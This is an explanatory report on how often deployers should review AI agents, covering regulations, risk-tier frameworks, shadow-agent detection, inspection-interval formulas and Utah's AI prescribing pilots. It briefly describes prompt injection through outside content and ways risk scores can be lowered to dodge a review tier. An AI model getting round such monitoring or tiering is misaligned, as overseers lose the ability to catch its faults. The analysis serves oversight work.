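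The time limits start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so they do not require it to discover incidents quickly. A company that examined its system once a year could learn of a harm eleven months after it happened and still report it on time. Only the monitoring duties require earlier discovery, and they set no numerical interval. A deployer should therefore use the deadlines to test its escalation procedure. With a two-day limit, a reviewer who finds a problem on a Friday cannot wait until a meeting the following week to raise it.

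These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a product that its supplier keeps rebuilding may not stay exempt for long.

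The Act does not mention agents. Its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", so an agent can fall under it, but whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The insurer's four systems would probably not be high-risk, because none of them prices life or health cover and the refund agent pays out money without assessing anyone's creditworthiness. The insurer would need to reassess the claims assistant if it began using the assistant's output to set premiums.

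*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, criticises this kind of supervision because periodic reports give regulators a poor view of what agents do. The insurer's refund agent, for example, makes about 180,000 refunds in 90 days, which a quarterly report would reduce to a few totals. An error in one refund in 10,000 would mean 18 cases, which an average could easily hide. By the time the authority read the report, the supplier might have replaced the model that made the errors. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not even require a regular report to the authority. The provider holds the monitoring data and supplies it after an incident or on request.

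The Act does not depend on reports alone. High-risk systems must record events automatically, an authority can demand those logs from the provider with a reasoned request, and serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. A live feed from every agent would give regulators more data than they could review and expose the details of customers who had given no cause for scrutiny. Access on request works well after a known failure, but it is of little use against a fault that nobody has noticed, because the authority has no reason to ask. The main safeguard against unnoticed faults is the deployer's own reviews, and the Act does not set how often they must happen.

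### Guidance written for agents

The two documents that deal most directly with agents are both advisory. Singapore's IMDA published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It recommends testing before deployment, a gradual release, continuous monitoring and regular checks that human approval still works, but it does not specify how often those checks should happen. Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, chose its biweekly check itself.

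The May 2026 joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the other four countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership is also advisory. It too lets each organisation set its own review interval, though its scenario of a compromised procurement agent implies that one check at deployment is not enough.

A customer may write voluntary guidance into a contract, and after an incident a court or an insurer may ask whether a company followed well-known advice. A deployer that departs from either document should record why.

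### A certifiable standard

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. The standard requires internal audits and senior management reviews at "planned intervals", which the organisation sets itself. The organisation must also assess risks and impacts on people at planned intervals or when significant changes are due. The standard does not address AI agents separately.

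Under the certification rules, a certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifying body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year without a full recertification. A supplier with a valid certificate should therefore have had an outside audit within roughly the past year. But the auditor examines the management system and samples the evidence for it, so a certificate does not show that anyone outside the company has looked at a particular agent. A deployer relying on a certificate should ask which systems it covers and which of them the auditor sampled.

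### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It binds US federal agencies, with exceptions such as national security systems. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards, with "periodic human review" where feasible. Monitoring should be able to detect changes to the system and to the setting where the agency uses it. The memorandum does not set separate rules for AI agents.

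OMB memorandum M-25-21 sets fixed intervals for paperwork, requiring agencies to update their inventory of AI uses at least yearly and their compliance plans every two years. The memorandum it replaced, M-24-10 of March 2024, was stricter about the systems themselves. It required human review, at least once a year and after significant modifications, of any AI that affected rights or safety. The US government has dropped a yearly minimum twice in about a year, first for its own agencies and then for banks. An executive order in the autumn of 2026 changed the government's terminology from artificial intelligence to super intelligence, so agency staff should check whether OMB has issued a newer memorandum.

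### Financial supervisors in Canada and Singapore

Unlike the American bank regulators, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) expressly includes AI in its guideline on model risk. The final version of Guideline E-23, from September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, whereas the 2017 version addressed deposit-taking institutions. The guideline is not legislation, but OSFI expects institutions to follow it and can raise shortcomings with them.

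Under E-23, an institution gives each model a risk rating, which determines how intensively and how often the institution reviews and monitors the model. The model's level of autonomy can affect the rating. The guideline doesn't specify an interval in months for any rating, so the institution must set the intervals itself, and an insurer operating in Canada has less than five months left to do so.

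The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to January 2026. The proposed guidelines cover AI agents and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their use of AI. Institutions would keep an AI inventory, assess how material each use is, and monitor systems after deployment, at intervals they choose themselves. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of it. The draft allowed a transition period of twelve months from the date of issue, so a financial firm in Singapore can work out its deadline by checking whether and when the final version was issued.

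### Which instruments name a number

| Instrument and status | Who it covers | Does it bind? | Fixed interval | Trigger | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (replaced April 2026) | US banks | No, though examiners used it | Review of each model at least yearly | Material change | Not mentioned |
| SR 26-2 (current) | US banks, mainly those over $30 billion | No | None | First use, wider use, or performance well outside expectations | Out of scope |
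| OCC framework (current) | OCC examiners of national banks | No | None | Deployment or material change | Yes |
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes | None for reviews; yearly reports on some biometric uses | Serious incident (2, 10 or 15 days), or signs of danger | Not by name |
| IMDA framework (updated May 2026) | Any organisation that deploys agents | No | None | Left to the organisation | Yes |
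| Five Eyes guidance (May 2026) | Any organisation that deploys agents | No | None | Left to the organisation | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that adopt it | Only by choice or contract | None in the text; yearly outside audit to keep a certificate | Significant change | Not by name |
| OMB M-25-21 (April 2025) | US federal agencies | Yes | Yearly inventory; compliance plan every two years | Changes that monitoring detects | Not by name |
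| OSFI E-23 (from May 2027) | Federally regulated financial institutions in Canada | Supervisory expectation | None | Changes to the model or problems in monitoring | Not by name |
| MAS guidelines (draft of November 2025) | Financial institutions in Singapore | No | None | Changes to the system | Yes |

Of these instruments, only SR 11-7, which is no longer in force, set an interval for reviewing each model. The remaining time periods apply to outside audits, inventories, plans, reports and incidents. None of the instruments specifies how often a person must review what a particular agent has been doing.

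That leaves a deployer free to choose, but several of these authorities now expect the interval to depend on the system's risk and rate of change. A single yearly review date for every system is hard to defend on those terms. The insurer reviews its scheduling agent and its far riskier infrastructure agent on the same schedule, once each December. If it operates in Canada, it will have to rate its models separately from May 2027. If it also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it must have an outside audit every year, whatever intervals it sets for the four systems.

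## Sorting agents and products into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of systems that get the same intensity and frequency of oversight. With tiers, a deployer that runs dozens of agents does not have to argue about each interval separately, and it can explain to an examiner why two systems have different ones. Assigning tiers takes four steps:

1. List every agent and AI-native product, with its owner, model version, tools, permissions and data.
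2. Score each system on the same set of factors.
3. Turn the scores into a tier by a rule set beforehand.
4. Have someone other than the owner check the scores.

Banks that rate the materiality of their models under SR 26-2 already do part of this sorting, though for simpler systems. Setting the number of days between reviews for each tier is a separate calculation.

### The inventory

An inventory entry should tell a stranger enough to score the system. The entry for the insurer's refund agent might look like this:

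| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer payments |
| Model and instructions | Version of each, with the date of the last change |
| Tools | Read customer records; issue a refund; save a note |
| Permissions | Refunds up to the set amount without approval |
| Data | Names, policies, bank details |
| Inputs | Customers' messages; policy records that the claims assistant helps to edit |
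| Tier | Current tier, date of scoring, name of the checker |

The insurer's current risk register has no field for inputs, so it doesn't show that the refund agent depends on the claims assistant's work.

Some financial firms in Singapore will soon need such a list. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* lists the fields in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines, which include each system's purpose, data, dependencies, validation status and risk rating. The authority issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Institutions should meet some of the expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). The authority also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

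A list of agents that people update by hand soon goes out of date. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that financial institutions build the list from the agents' configuration files. A scanner records the model version, the tools, the declared links to other agents and a fingerprint of the instructions whenever someone changes a file, and also on a fixed schedule. An agent cannot run without a "validated" entry, so teams have to list any agent they want to use. IMDA similarly recommends one central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and permissions.

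### Agents that nobody listed

Neither method finds an agent that an employee built alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that software inventories look for installed products, and a script of a few dozen lines has no installer. Such a script can still run commands with all the privileges of the person who started it. The paper cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it does not measure how many of these people had built agents.

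Canale and Soulis wrote a detector for AI agents on Windows computers. It looks for programs that connect to a known AI service, checks whether they also run commands, and compares this with configuration files, installed software and the record of what has run before. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simpler rules based only on program behaviour raised false alarms on every program that acted like an agent but connected to a non-AI service. The detector raised no false alarms on these programs and found every agent in most runs.

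However, the detector caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. It scans every hour, so if scans were independent, all eight in a working day would miss such an agent about 4% of the time. An agent that runs for a few seconds each night could go undetected for much longer, and the detector does not cover agents that run in the cloud. A test on one machine is also weak evidence of detection rates across a whole company.

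The insurer should therefore also search its invoices from AI suppliers and the access keys it has issued. It should let staff declare agents they have built themselves without penalty, because people who expect a reprimand will keep quiet. The insurer should switch off any newly found agent, or treat it as high-risk, until someone has scored it.

### Factors that raise harm or likelihood

Eight factors cover most of what matters. Four of them mainly affect how much harm a fault could do.

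Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action. If staff can undo it, they can repair mistakes found in a review, and more frequent reviews leave less to repair. If they cannot, reviews are mainly useful for confirming that the limits and human checkpoints still work.

Scope of actions is the range of actions an agent can take. The wider it is, the more often reviewers should check the agent's permissions. The score should include whatever other agents do with the agent's output when no person checks it first. For example, an agent that only enters a date may in effect be deciding who gets paid if another agent issues payments based on that date.

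The risk of giving an agent sensitive data depends partly on whether the agent can send that data elsewhere. An agent that reads medical files but can't send anything is less dangerous than one with access to only a few such files and an email account. Nobody can undo a leak, so reviewers should frequently check which people and systems have access.

Volume of actions has the most direct effect on the interval, because errors build up in proportion to it.

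The other four factors mainly affect how likely a fault is to occur and go unnoticed. The more autonomously an agent acts, the more mistakes are left for the next review to find. Exposure to outside content, such as web pages or customers' documents, lets an attacker plant text that the agent may follow as an instruction. This can happen at any time, so a review that finds no problems one month is weak evidence about the next. An agent linked to other agents can pick up their errors, and a change to one agent is a reason to check those that depend on it. When an agent or product changes often, evidence from earlier reviews goes out of date sooner.

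IMDA's framework also separates harm from likelihood. It counts access to external systems under both, because an agent can leak data through them and take in hostile content from them.

Complexity is more contentious. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the Singapore authority's draft guidelines would have institutions judge each use of AI by factors including its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. ASIFMA (2026), a financial industry association in Asia, objected to making complexity a main driver of the risk category, arguing that risk comes from how an institution uses AI. The OCC takes a similar view in its framework for examiners, where a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. But IMDA lists complex tasks and complex systems among the factors that make errors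 more likely. These positions are compatible if complexity counts only towards the likelihood of errors, so that a complex system that can do little damage stays in a low tier.

### TrustX ARC and the worst-factor rule

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes the Responsible AI Institute's method for scoring agents that organisations build themselves. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Some match the factors above, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. Others include "blast radius", which runs from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public, and persistence, or how long the agent keeps information in memory. The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, up to L5, where the user can only watch.

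The tier follows from these rules:

- **High (Tier 3):** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.
- **Medium (Tier 2):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Low (Tier 1):** every dimension scores 1.

A system of several agents gets the tier of its riskiest member. Liu and colleagues applied the rules to typical examples of seven kinds of agent:

| Kind of agent | Average score | Dimensions that score 3 | Tier |
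|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 2 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a driverless car | 1.92 | 4 | High |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 1 | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |

The decision support system advises people such as doctors and works with regulated data. If the average alone set the tier, with 1.5 as the boundary, this system would count as low-risk, because eight scores of 1 would offset the 3 for data sensitivity. The more factors a deployer adds, the less a single high score affects the average. With twelve factors, raising one from 1 to 3 lifts the average by only 0.17.

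In practice, an agent's ARC tier depends only on its highest factor score. The average never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and any such score already puts the agent in the medium tier or higher.

Liu and colleagues expect some readers to find the rule too restrictive. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. This reasoning is convincing for harm, since an agent that can destroy the policy database is dangerous even if it has no memory and reads nothing confidential. The reasoning is less convincing for autonomy, because an autonomous agent can do little damage without the power to act. The insurer's scheduling agent can do nothing worse than book the wrong room, but ARC would put it in the high tier because it works at L5.

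The other three systems would fall into the same tier because the refund agent can execute payments, the claims assistant reads regulated data, and the infrastructure agent can take irreversible actions. With all four in one tier, the insurer would still have no guidance on which to review most often. Even the published examples include no kind of agent in the low tier.

The examples illustrate the method but do not test it on real systems. Nobody compared the scores of different assessors or checked whether high-tier agents cause more harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. In their table, for example, they describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments but give them a 1 for action authority, which ARC defines as "read-only or advisory". A 3, for full authority to execute transactions, would have moved them to the high tier.

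A deployer can reduce crowding in the top tier by assigning a separate tier to each type of action an agent takes. Dayos, the software company in IMDA's case studies, scores each type of IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human oversight is realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fall in the lowest tier, and the agent resolves them without an engineer. For the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore needs frequent human oversight for only part of the agent's work. This works if software enforces the boundary between tiers, since an agent that sorts its own requests could put one in the wrong tier.

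### Recursive Governance and links between agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate a single risk score from three quantities. Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong output could cause. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score adds up a weight for each tool the agent has: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading an outside source, 2.5 for making a reversible change and 5 for an irreversible one. It stops at 20. The formula is:

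risk score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, which is the highest-risk tier here, whereas ARC's numbering runs the other way. Agents that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and those with lower scores are in Tier 3.

Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 7, and an autonomy of 4 because staff see only the exceptions. Its tools read records (0.5), save notes (2.5) and issue refunds (5), so its tool score is 8. The result is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 8 = 20.0, which falls in the middle tier.

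The cap on the tool score prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating an agent's total. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the tool weights to impact times autonomy would give 32, near the top of their inventory, while the capped formula gives 9.2. They also state that the number of tools alone can never lift an agent's tier, which is wrong. Tools can add up to 8 points, which is too little to take an agent from zero to the middle tier but enough to lift one that is already close. For example, an agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3 scores 14.4 before tools, in the lowest tier, and forty read-only internal tools would raise it to 22.4, in the middle tier.

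Multiplying impact by autonomy is a more serious weakness. If a person approves every action, the score cannot exceed 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.0, so the agent stays in the lowest tier however dangerous its tools are. The tier then relies heavily on approvers, who may be tired or hurried. The formula also has no separate term for outside content or rate of change.

The method's main addition is a map of the links between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails a behavioural test, the system blocks every agent directly or indirectly downstream of it. Each blocked agent also gets a severity score, which rises by 15 for each failed agent upstream and by 5 for each blocked one. Blocking reflects whether an agent's inputs are trustworthy today, so it does not change the agent's tier, which describes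 how much harm the agent could do.

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents with 15 links and forced one high-risk agent to fail. The system blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The rule's definition guaranteed this result, so the test confirms only that the program follows the rule. The simulation ran no language model, and the only failure was the planned one.

It also didn't cover high-risk agents that rely on lower-risk ones, because all four high-risk agents stood at the start of their chains. In a real company, a minor agent that tidies up customer records may feed one that pays out money. Under this method, the minor agent would get light testing even though its mistakes could cause wrong payments. Counting the unchecked use of an agent's output as part of that agent's scope corrects this.

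The map also misses any effect that passes through a link it doesn't list. The insurer's claims assistant affects the refund agent only through shared policy records, so the insurer would have to include shared databases in the map. Blocking everything downstream can also be disruptive. If the claims assistant failed a minor test, the insurer might rather check refunds by hand for a day than stop 2,000 payments.

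### The insurer's four systems

A better rule for the insurer is to set the tier by the worst harm score, because one kind of harm does not cancel another. The insurer then raises the system by one tier if its average likelihood score is above 2. Averaging is reasonable because likelihood factors can partly offset one another. For example, a person who reads every draft will catch some of the errors that a weekly update introduces. The cut-off of 2 is a judgement, and the insurer should record the reasons for it.

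| | Scheduling agent | Refund agent | Claims assistant | Infrastructure agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Scope of actions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensitivity of data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Volume of actions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside content | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Links to other agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate of change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst harm score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
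| Average likelihood score | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of all eight | 1.25 | 2.38 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Insurer's tier** | **Low** | **High** | **Medium** | **High** |
| Tier under ARC | High | High | High | High |
| Tier under Recursive Governance | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The infrastructure agent and the claims assistant have the same average score, 2.0, although only the infrastructure agent can wipe out the insurer's records. Its quiet days and internal inputs lower its average, but they don't make a bad change less destructive. It is in the high tier because of what it can do to the databases. Backups that the agent can't access would improve its reversibility score, but its scope would keep it in the high tier. The insurer could instead split it into one agent that reads logs and restarts servers and another that changes databases. Only the second would then be certain to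 need the closest oversight.

The refund agent is in the high tier because it pays out money 2,000 times a day, mostly without approval. The insurer can ask a customer to return a wrong refund but cannot count on getting it back.

The claims assistant is a borderline case. It reads medical details, but the insurer's software lets it write only to the customer whose claim is open, so it has few ways to leak them. Handlers approve every action, which offsets the risk from weekly updates and outside documents. If the insurer let the assistant send routine requests without approval, its autonomy score would rise to 2, its average likelihood to 2.25 and its tier to high. The *Recursive Governance* formula gives the claims assistant only 6.2, despite its impact of 5 and tool score of 8. The scheduling agent gets 7.4 with an impact of 2 and a tool score of 3.5, so the formula would rank it higher,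 although it moves meetings rather than reading medical claims.

The scheduling agent is in the low tier despite its autonomy because staff can undo anything it does. It can see when people are free but not what their meetings are about.

### Low scores and old scores

The owner of an agent or product has reasons to give it a low risk score, because a low tier means fewer reviews and often a faster launch. At MSD, a pharmaceutical company in IMDA's case studies, agents with little agency go through a lightweight approval process, while those with the most agency need an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it gives teams a reason to understate how much agency their agents have.

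Owners can also lower a score without lying. Suppose the infrastructure agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and six tools: two that read internal data, two that make reversible changes and two that make irreversible changes to databases. Under the *Recursive Governance* formula it scores 30.4, which puts it in the highest tier. If an engineer merged the two database tools into one, the agent could still do the same things, but its score would fall to 28.4, just below the cut-off.

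Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner set the impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it. A busy executive may sign without looking, so it is safer if the checker works from the inventory and scores the system before seeing the owner's figures. If the scores differ, the higher one should stand until the two people resolve the difference. The checker should also try a few forbidden actions, since a limit that exists only in the agent's written instructions may not hold. If time is short, the checker should prioritise systems in the low tier and those just below a cut-off, because an error there leaves a dangerous system with the fewest reviews.

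Even a score assigned honestly can go out of date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC assesses an agent at a single point in time, and they advise users to reassess it when its capabilities, tools or setting change. Such changes should prompt a review of the agent's tier, but somebody has to report them. In case nobody does, the insurer can give every tier assignment an expiry date, after which the system counts as high-risk until someone scores it again. It can also have software compare each agent's live permissions with its inventory entry every night. For example, if an administrator let the scheduling agent read meeting titles, the agent would have access to news of planned dismissals, and the comparison would flag the new permission by the next morning.

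## Calculating the interval and deciding when to change it

A tier shows which systems need review most often, but not how many days to leave between reviews. Specialists have no agreed way to find that number. Rao and colleagues list cadence as an open question, and their short section on it consists almost entirely of questions collected from the NIST workshops and the literature. Workshop attendees asked whether events, the passage of time or both should set the pace of monitoring. One asked how to run normal software monitoring on a faster schedule. Others asked how to use monitoring data over the long term, beyond individual incidents, and how often to re-evaluate a system. Questions from the literature include when an organisation should stop re-evaluating a model and whether withdrawing it from use is reason enough to stop.

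For over sixty years, maintenance engineers have worked on how often to test equipment that can fail unnoticed. A backup generator that fails in March can stay broken until someone tests it in June, but testing it every hour would cost more than the failures. An agent that starts misreading a refund rule poses much the same problem, because it keeps running with no sign of the fault.

### The inspection model

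*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known solution, which Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. It concerns a single system that fails at a random moment, and only an inspection can reveal the failure. The owner pays a fixed sum for each inspection and a further sum for each unit of time between the failure and its discovery. If the system fails between the fourth and fifth inspections, for example, the owner pays for five inspections and for the wait until the fifth. The best schedule has the lowest expected total cost.

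Finding the exact schedule takes trial and error. Kaio and Osaki use a simpler approximation, in which the number of inspections per unit of time is √(hr/2c). Here c is the cost of an inspection, h is the cost per unit of time of an undiscovered failure, and r is the current failure rate. In their test on a hypothetical system whose failure rate rises with age, the approximate schedule had an expected cost of 95.54, less than half a percent above the exact schedule's 95.11.

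If the failure rate is constant, a deployer can calculate the review interval with simple mathematics. Let T be the number of months between reviews, c the cost of one review, L the average number of new faults per month, and h the harm each undetected fault does per month.

1. Reviews cost c/T per month.
2. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so its average detection delay is T/2, and it does hT/2 of harm in that time.
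3. L faults start each month, so the harm averages LhT/2 per month.

cost per month = c/T + LhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(Lh))

Kaio and Osaki's approximation gives the same interval when r never changes.

A fault here is a problem that persists until somebody fixes it. If one misread rule causes hundreds of wrong refunds, L counts it as one fault. The formula also assumes that faults arrive independently, that their harms add up, and that each review finds every fault. The first assumption fails if one bad update causes several faults at once. The second fails if two faults together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as can happen when agents pass errors to each other. The third is the least realistic, but a small change to the formula can relax it.

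### Intervals for the insurer's four systems

Suppose a review of the refund agent costs the insurer £5,000, a new fault starts every four months on average (L = 0.25), and each undetected fault costs £20,000 a month. The insurer would lose about that much each month if one refund in 100 were wrong and each mistake cost £33. The best interval is √(2 × 5,000/(0.25 × 20,000)) = √2, or about 1.4 months.

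| Months between reviews | Reviews, per month | Harm, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £10,000 | £1,250 | £11,250 |
| 1 | £5,000 | £2,500 | £7,500 |
| 1.4 | £3,535 | £3,535 | £7,070 |
| 2 | £2,500 | £5,000 | £7,500 |
| 3 | £1,667 | £7,500 | £9,167 |
| 12 | £417 | £30,000 | £30,417 |

The total cost changes little near the best interval. Reviewing every month or every two months costs only 6% more, so the insurer can round to a convenient date. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs 25% more.

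Rough estimates are also good enough for most purposes, because the formula takes a square root. If the true fault rate is four times the estimate, the calculated interval is only twice as long as it should be. If the insurer knew only that the refund agent develops a fault somewhere between once a month and once every sixteen months, an estimate of one every four months would keep the cost within 25% of the lowest possible.

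The same calculation for all four systems, again with invented figures, gives very different intervals:

| System | c | L | h | Best interval | Cost per month at best interval | Cost per month with yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | £2,000 | 0.1 | £500 | 8.9 months | £447 | £467 |
| Refund agent | £5,000 | 0.25 | £20,000 | 1.4 months | £7,070 | £30,417 |
| Claims assistant | £8,000 | 0.5 | £50,000 | 24 days | £20,000 | £150,667 |
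| Infrastructure agent | £5,000 | 0.25 | £2,000,000 | 4.3 days | £70,700 | £3,000,417 |

For the scheduling agent, a yearly review costs £20 a month more than the best interval, which is hardly enough to justify scheduling an extra review. For the infrastructure agent, a yearly review costs more than forty times as much as the best interval. A weekly review would cost about 12% more than one every 4.3 days and would be much easier to organise.

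The infrastructure agent's figure for harm is an expected cost, because reviews of this agent mainly find dangerous permissions, not damage in progress. If such a permission has a one in ten chance per month of causing a £20 million accident, its expected harm is £2 million a month. If the insurer adds a human checkpoint, so that an engineer has to approve overwrites as well as deletions, and this cuts the chance to one in forty, the expected harm falls to £500,000 a month and the best interval doubles to 8.6 days. The combined cost of reviews and harm halves, saving about £35,400 a month, so the checkpoint is worth having if the engineers' time costs less than that.

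The claims assistant is in a lower tier than the refund agent but has a shorter interval. Weekly updates give it twice the refund agent's fault rate, and a wrong decision on a claim can cost far more than a wrong refund. The tier scores don't include the cost of a review or the money at stake. When the two methods give conflicting results, the insurer should check its inputs. The £50,000 may include harm from mistakes that claims handlers would catch before approving an action. If they catch three-quarters of them, the harm falls to £12,500 a month and the interval doubles to about seven weeks.

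One of the two agents in the high tier also needs reviews ten times as often as the other. A deployer can deal with this by setting a maximum interval for each tier and using the calculation to shorten it for particular systems. A system's owner should not be able to exceed the maximum just by producing a low estimate of harm.

### Reviews that miss faults

Suppose each review finds a given fault with probability p. The fault waits T/2 on average for the first review, and then another full interval for every review that misses it. The average number of misses is 1/p − 1, so the average detection delay is T(1/p − 1/2). The best interval becomes:

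T = √(c/(Lh(1/p − 1/2)))

Kaio and Osaki's formula for inspections that miss failures reduces to this one when the failure rate is constant and an inspection takes no time. If reviewers of the refund agent find only half the faults, p is 0.5 and the best interval falls from 1.4 months to 0.8 months, or about 25 days. With a yearly review, the same reviewers would take 18 months on average to find a fault.

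The insurer could also spend the money on better reviews. At p = 0.5, the refund agent costs about £12,250 a month even at its best review interval. A review that found every fault could cost £15,000 instead of £5,000 and leave the insurer no worse off, if it held one about every ten weeks. A more thorough method is therefore worth a great deal here, though deployers who are unhappy with what their reviews find tend to ask for more reviews instead.

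The value of p depends on the fault as well as the reviewers, because random checks are likely to miss rare errors. A deployer can estimate p by planting a few known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

One of Kaio and Osaki's results does not transfer to AI agents. They show that when inspections are fallible, the first interval should be longer than the later ones. This is because their system is certain to be working at the start, whereas a clean result from a fallible inspection leaves some doubt. A newly launched agent may already have faults, so its first interval should be short.

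### What a clean record supports

To lengthen an interval safely, a deployer needs to know how much a run of good results is worth. If a system gets a fraction e of its cases wrong, the chance that n independent cases are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 100 checked cases without an error put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The rule gets its name because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a higher error rate would pass all 100 checks less than 5% of the time. A result of no errors in 100 cases does not mean that the rate is close to 3%, or that there is a 95% probability that it is lower.

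If reviewers find errors, the 3 rises to about 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. One error in 500 cases therefore supports a limit of about 0.9%, instead of 0.6% for no errors.

The same reasoning applies to time. If new faults arrive at a constant rate and reviews find them all, m months without a new fault put L below about 3/m. A year without a new fault supports only the claim that L is below 0.25, the value in the insurer's calculation for the refund agent. The insurer would need thirty months without one to support the scheduling agent's figure of 0.1.

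### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing staged reductions in human review on real patients. In a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027, the company Nolla Health lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system covers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne, and selects from treatment pathways the company has approved in advance.

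Two other Utah pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's covers nearly 200 common medicines, and the law firm Dinsmore describes its stages in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Legion's covers psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published that pilot's conditions.

| Company | Physician approves beforehand | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
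| Nolla Health | Every prescription for the first 100 patients | Daily, in a stage that runs to 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement required | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | No separate stage | Random sample of about 10% |

If physicians found no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% by the rule of three. Reviewing 500 cases without finding an error would lower the limit to about 0.6%, so the system could still get one prescription in 170 wrong when daily review ends. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor basis for relaxing review of a drug with dangerous side effects.

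These limits assume that the first 100 patients represent the later ones, but early users of an app may be younger or have milder acne than those who follow. Doctronic's pilot partly addresses this by starting a new count for each class of drug, since a good record on asthma medicines is weak evidence about blood pressure tablets. The limits also assume that cases are independent, and repeat prescriptions for the same patient are not.

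The system must also stay the same. If Nolla replaced its model after the 400th patient, the earlier record would describe a system that no longer existed. This is a serious problem for the insurer's claims assistant, which changes every week. If reviewers check 60 claim files a week and find no errors, they can put the error rate below about 5% only for that week's version.

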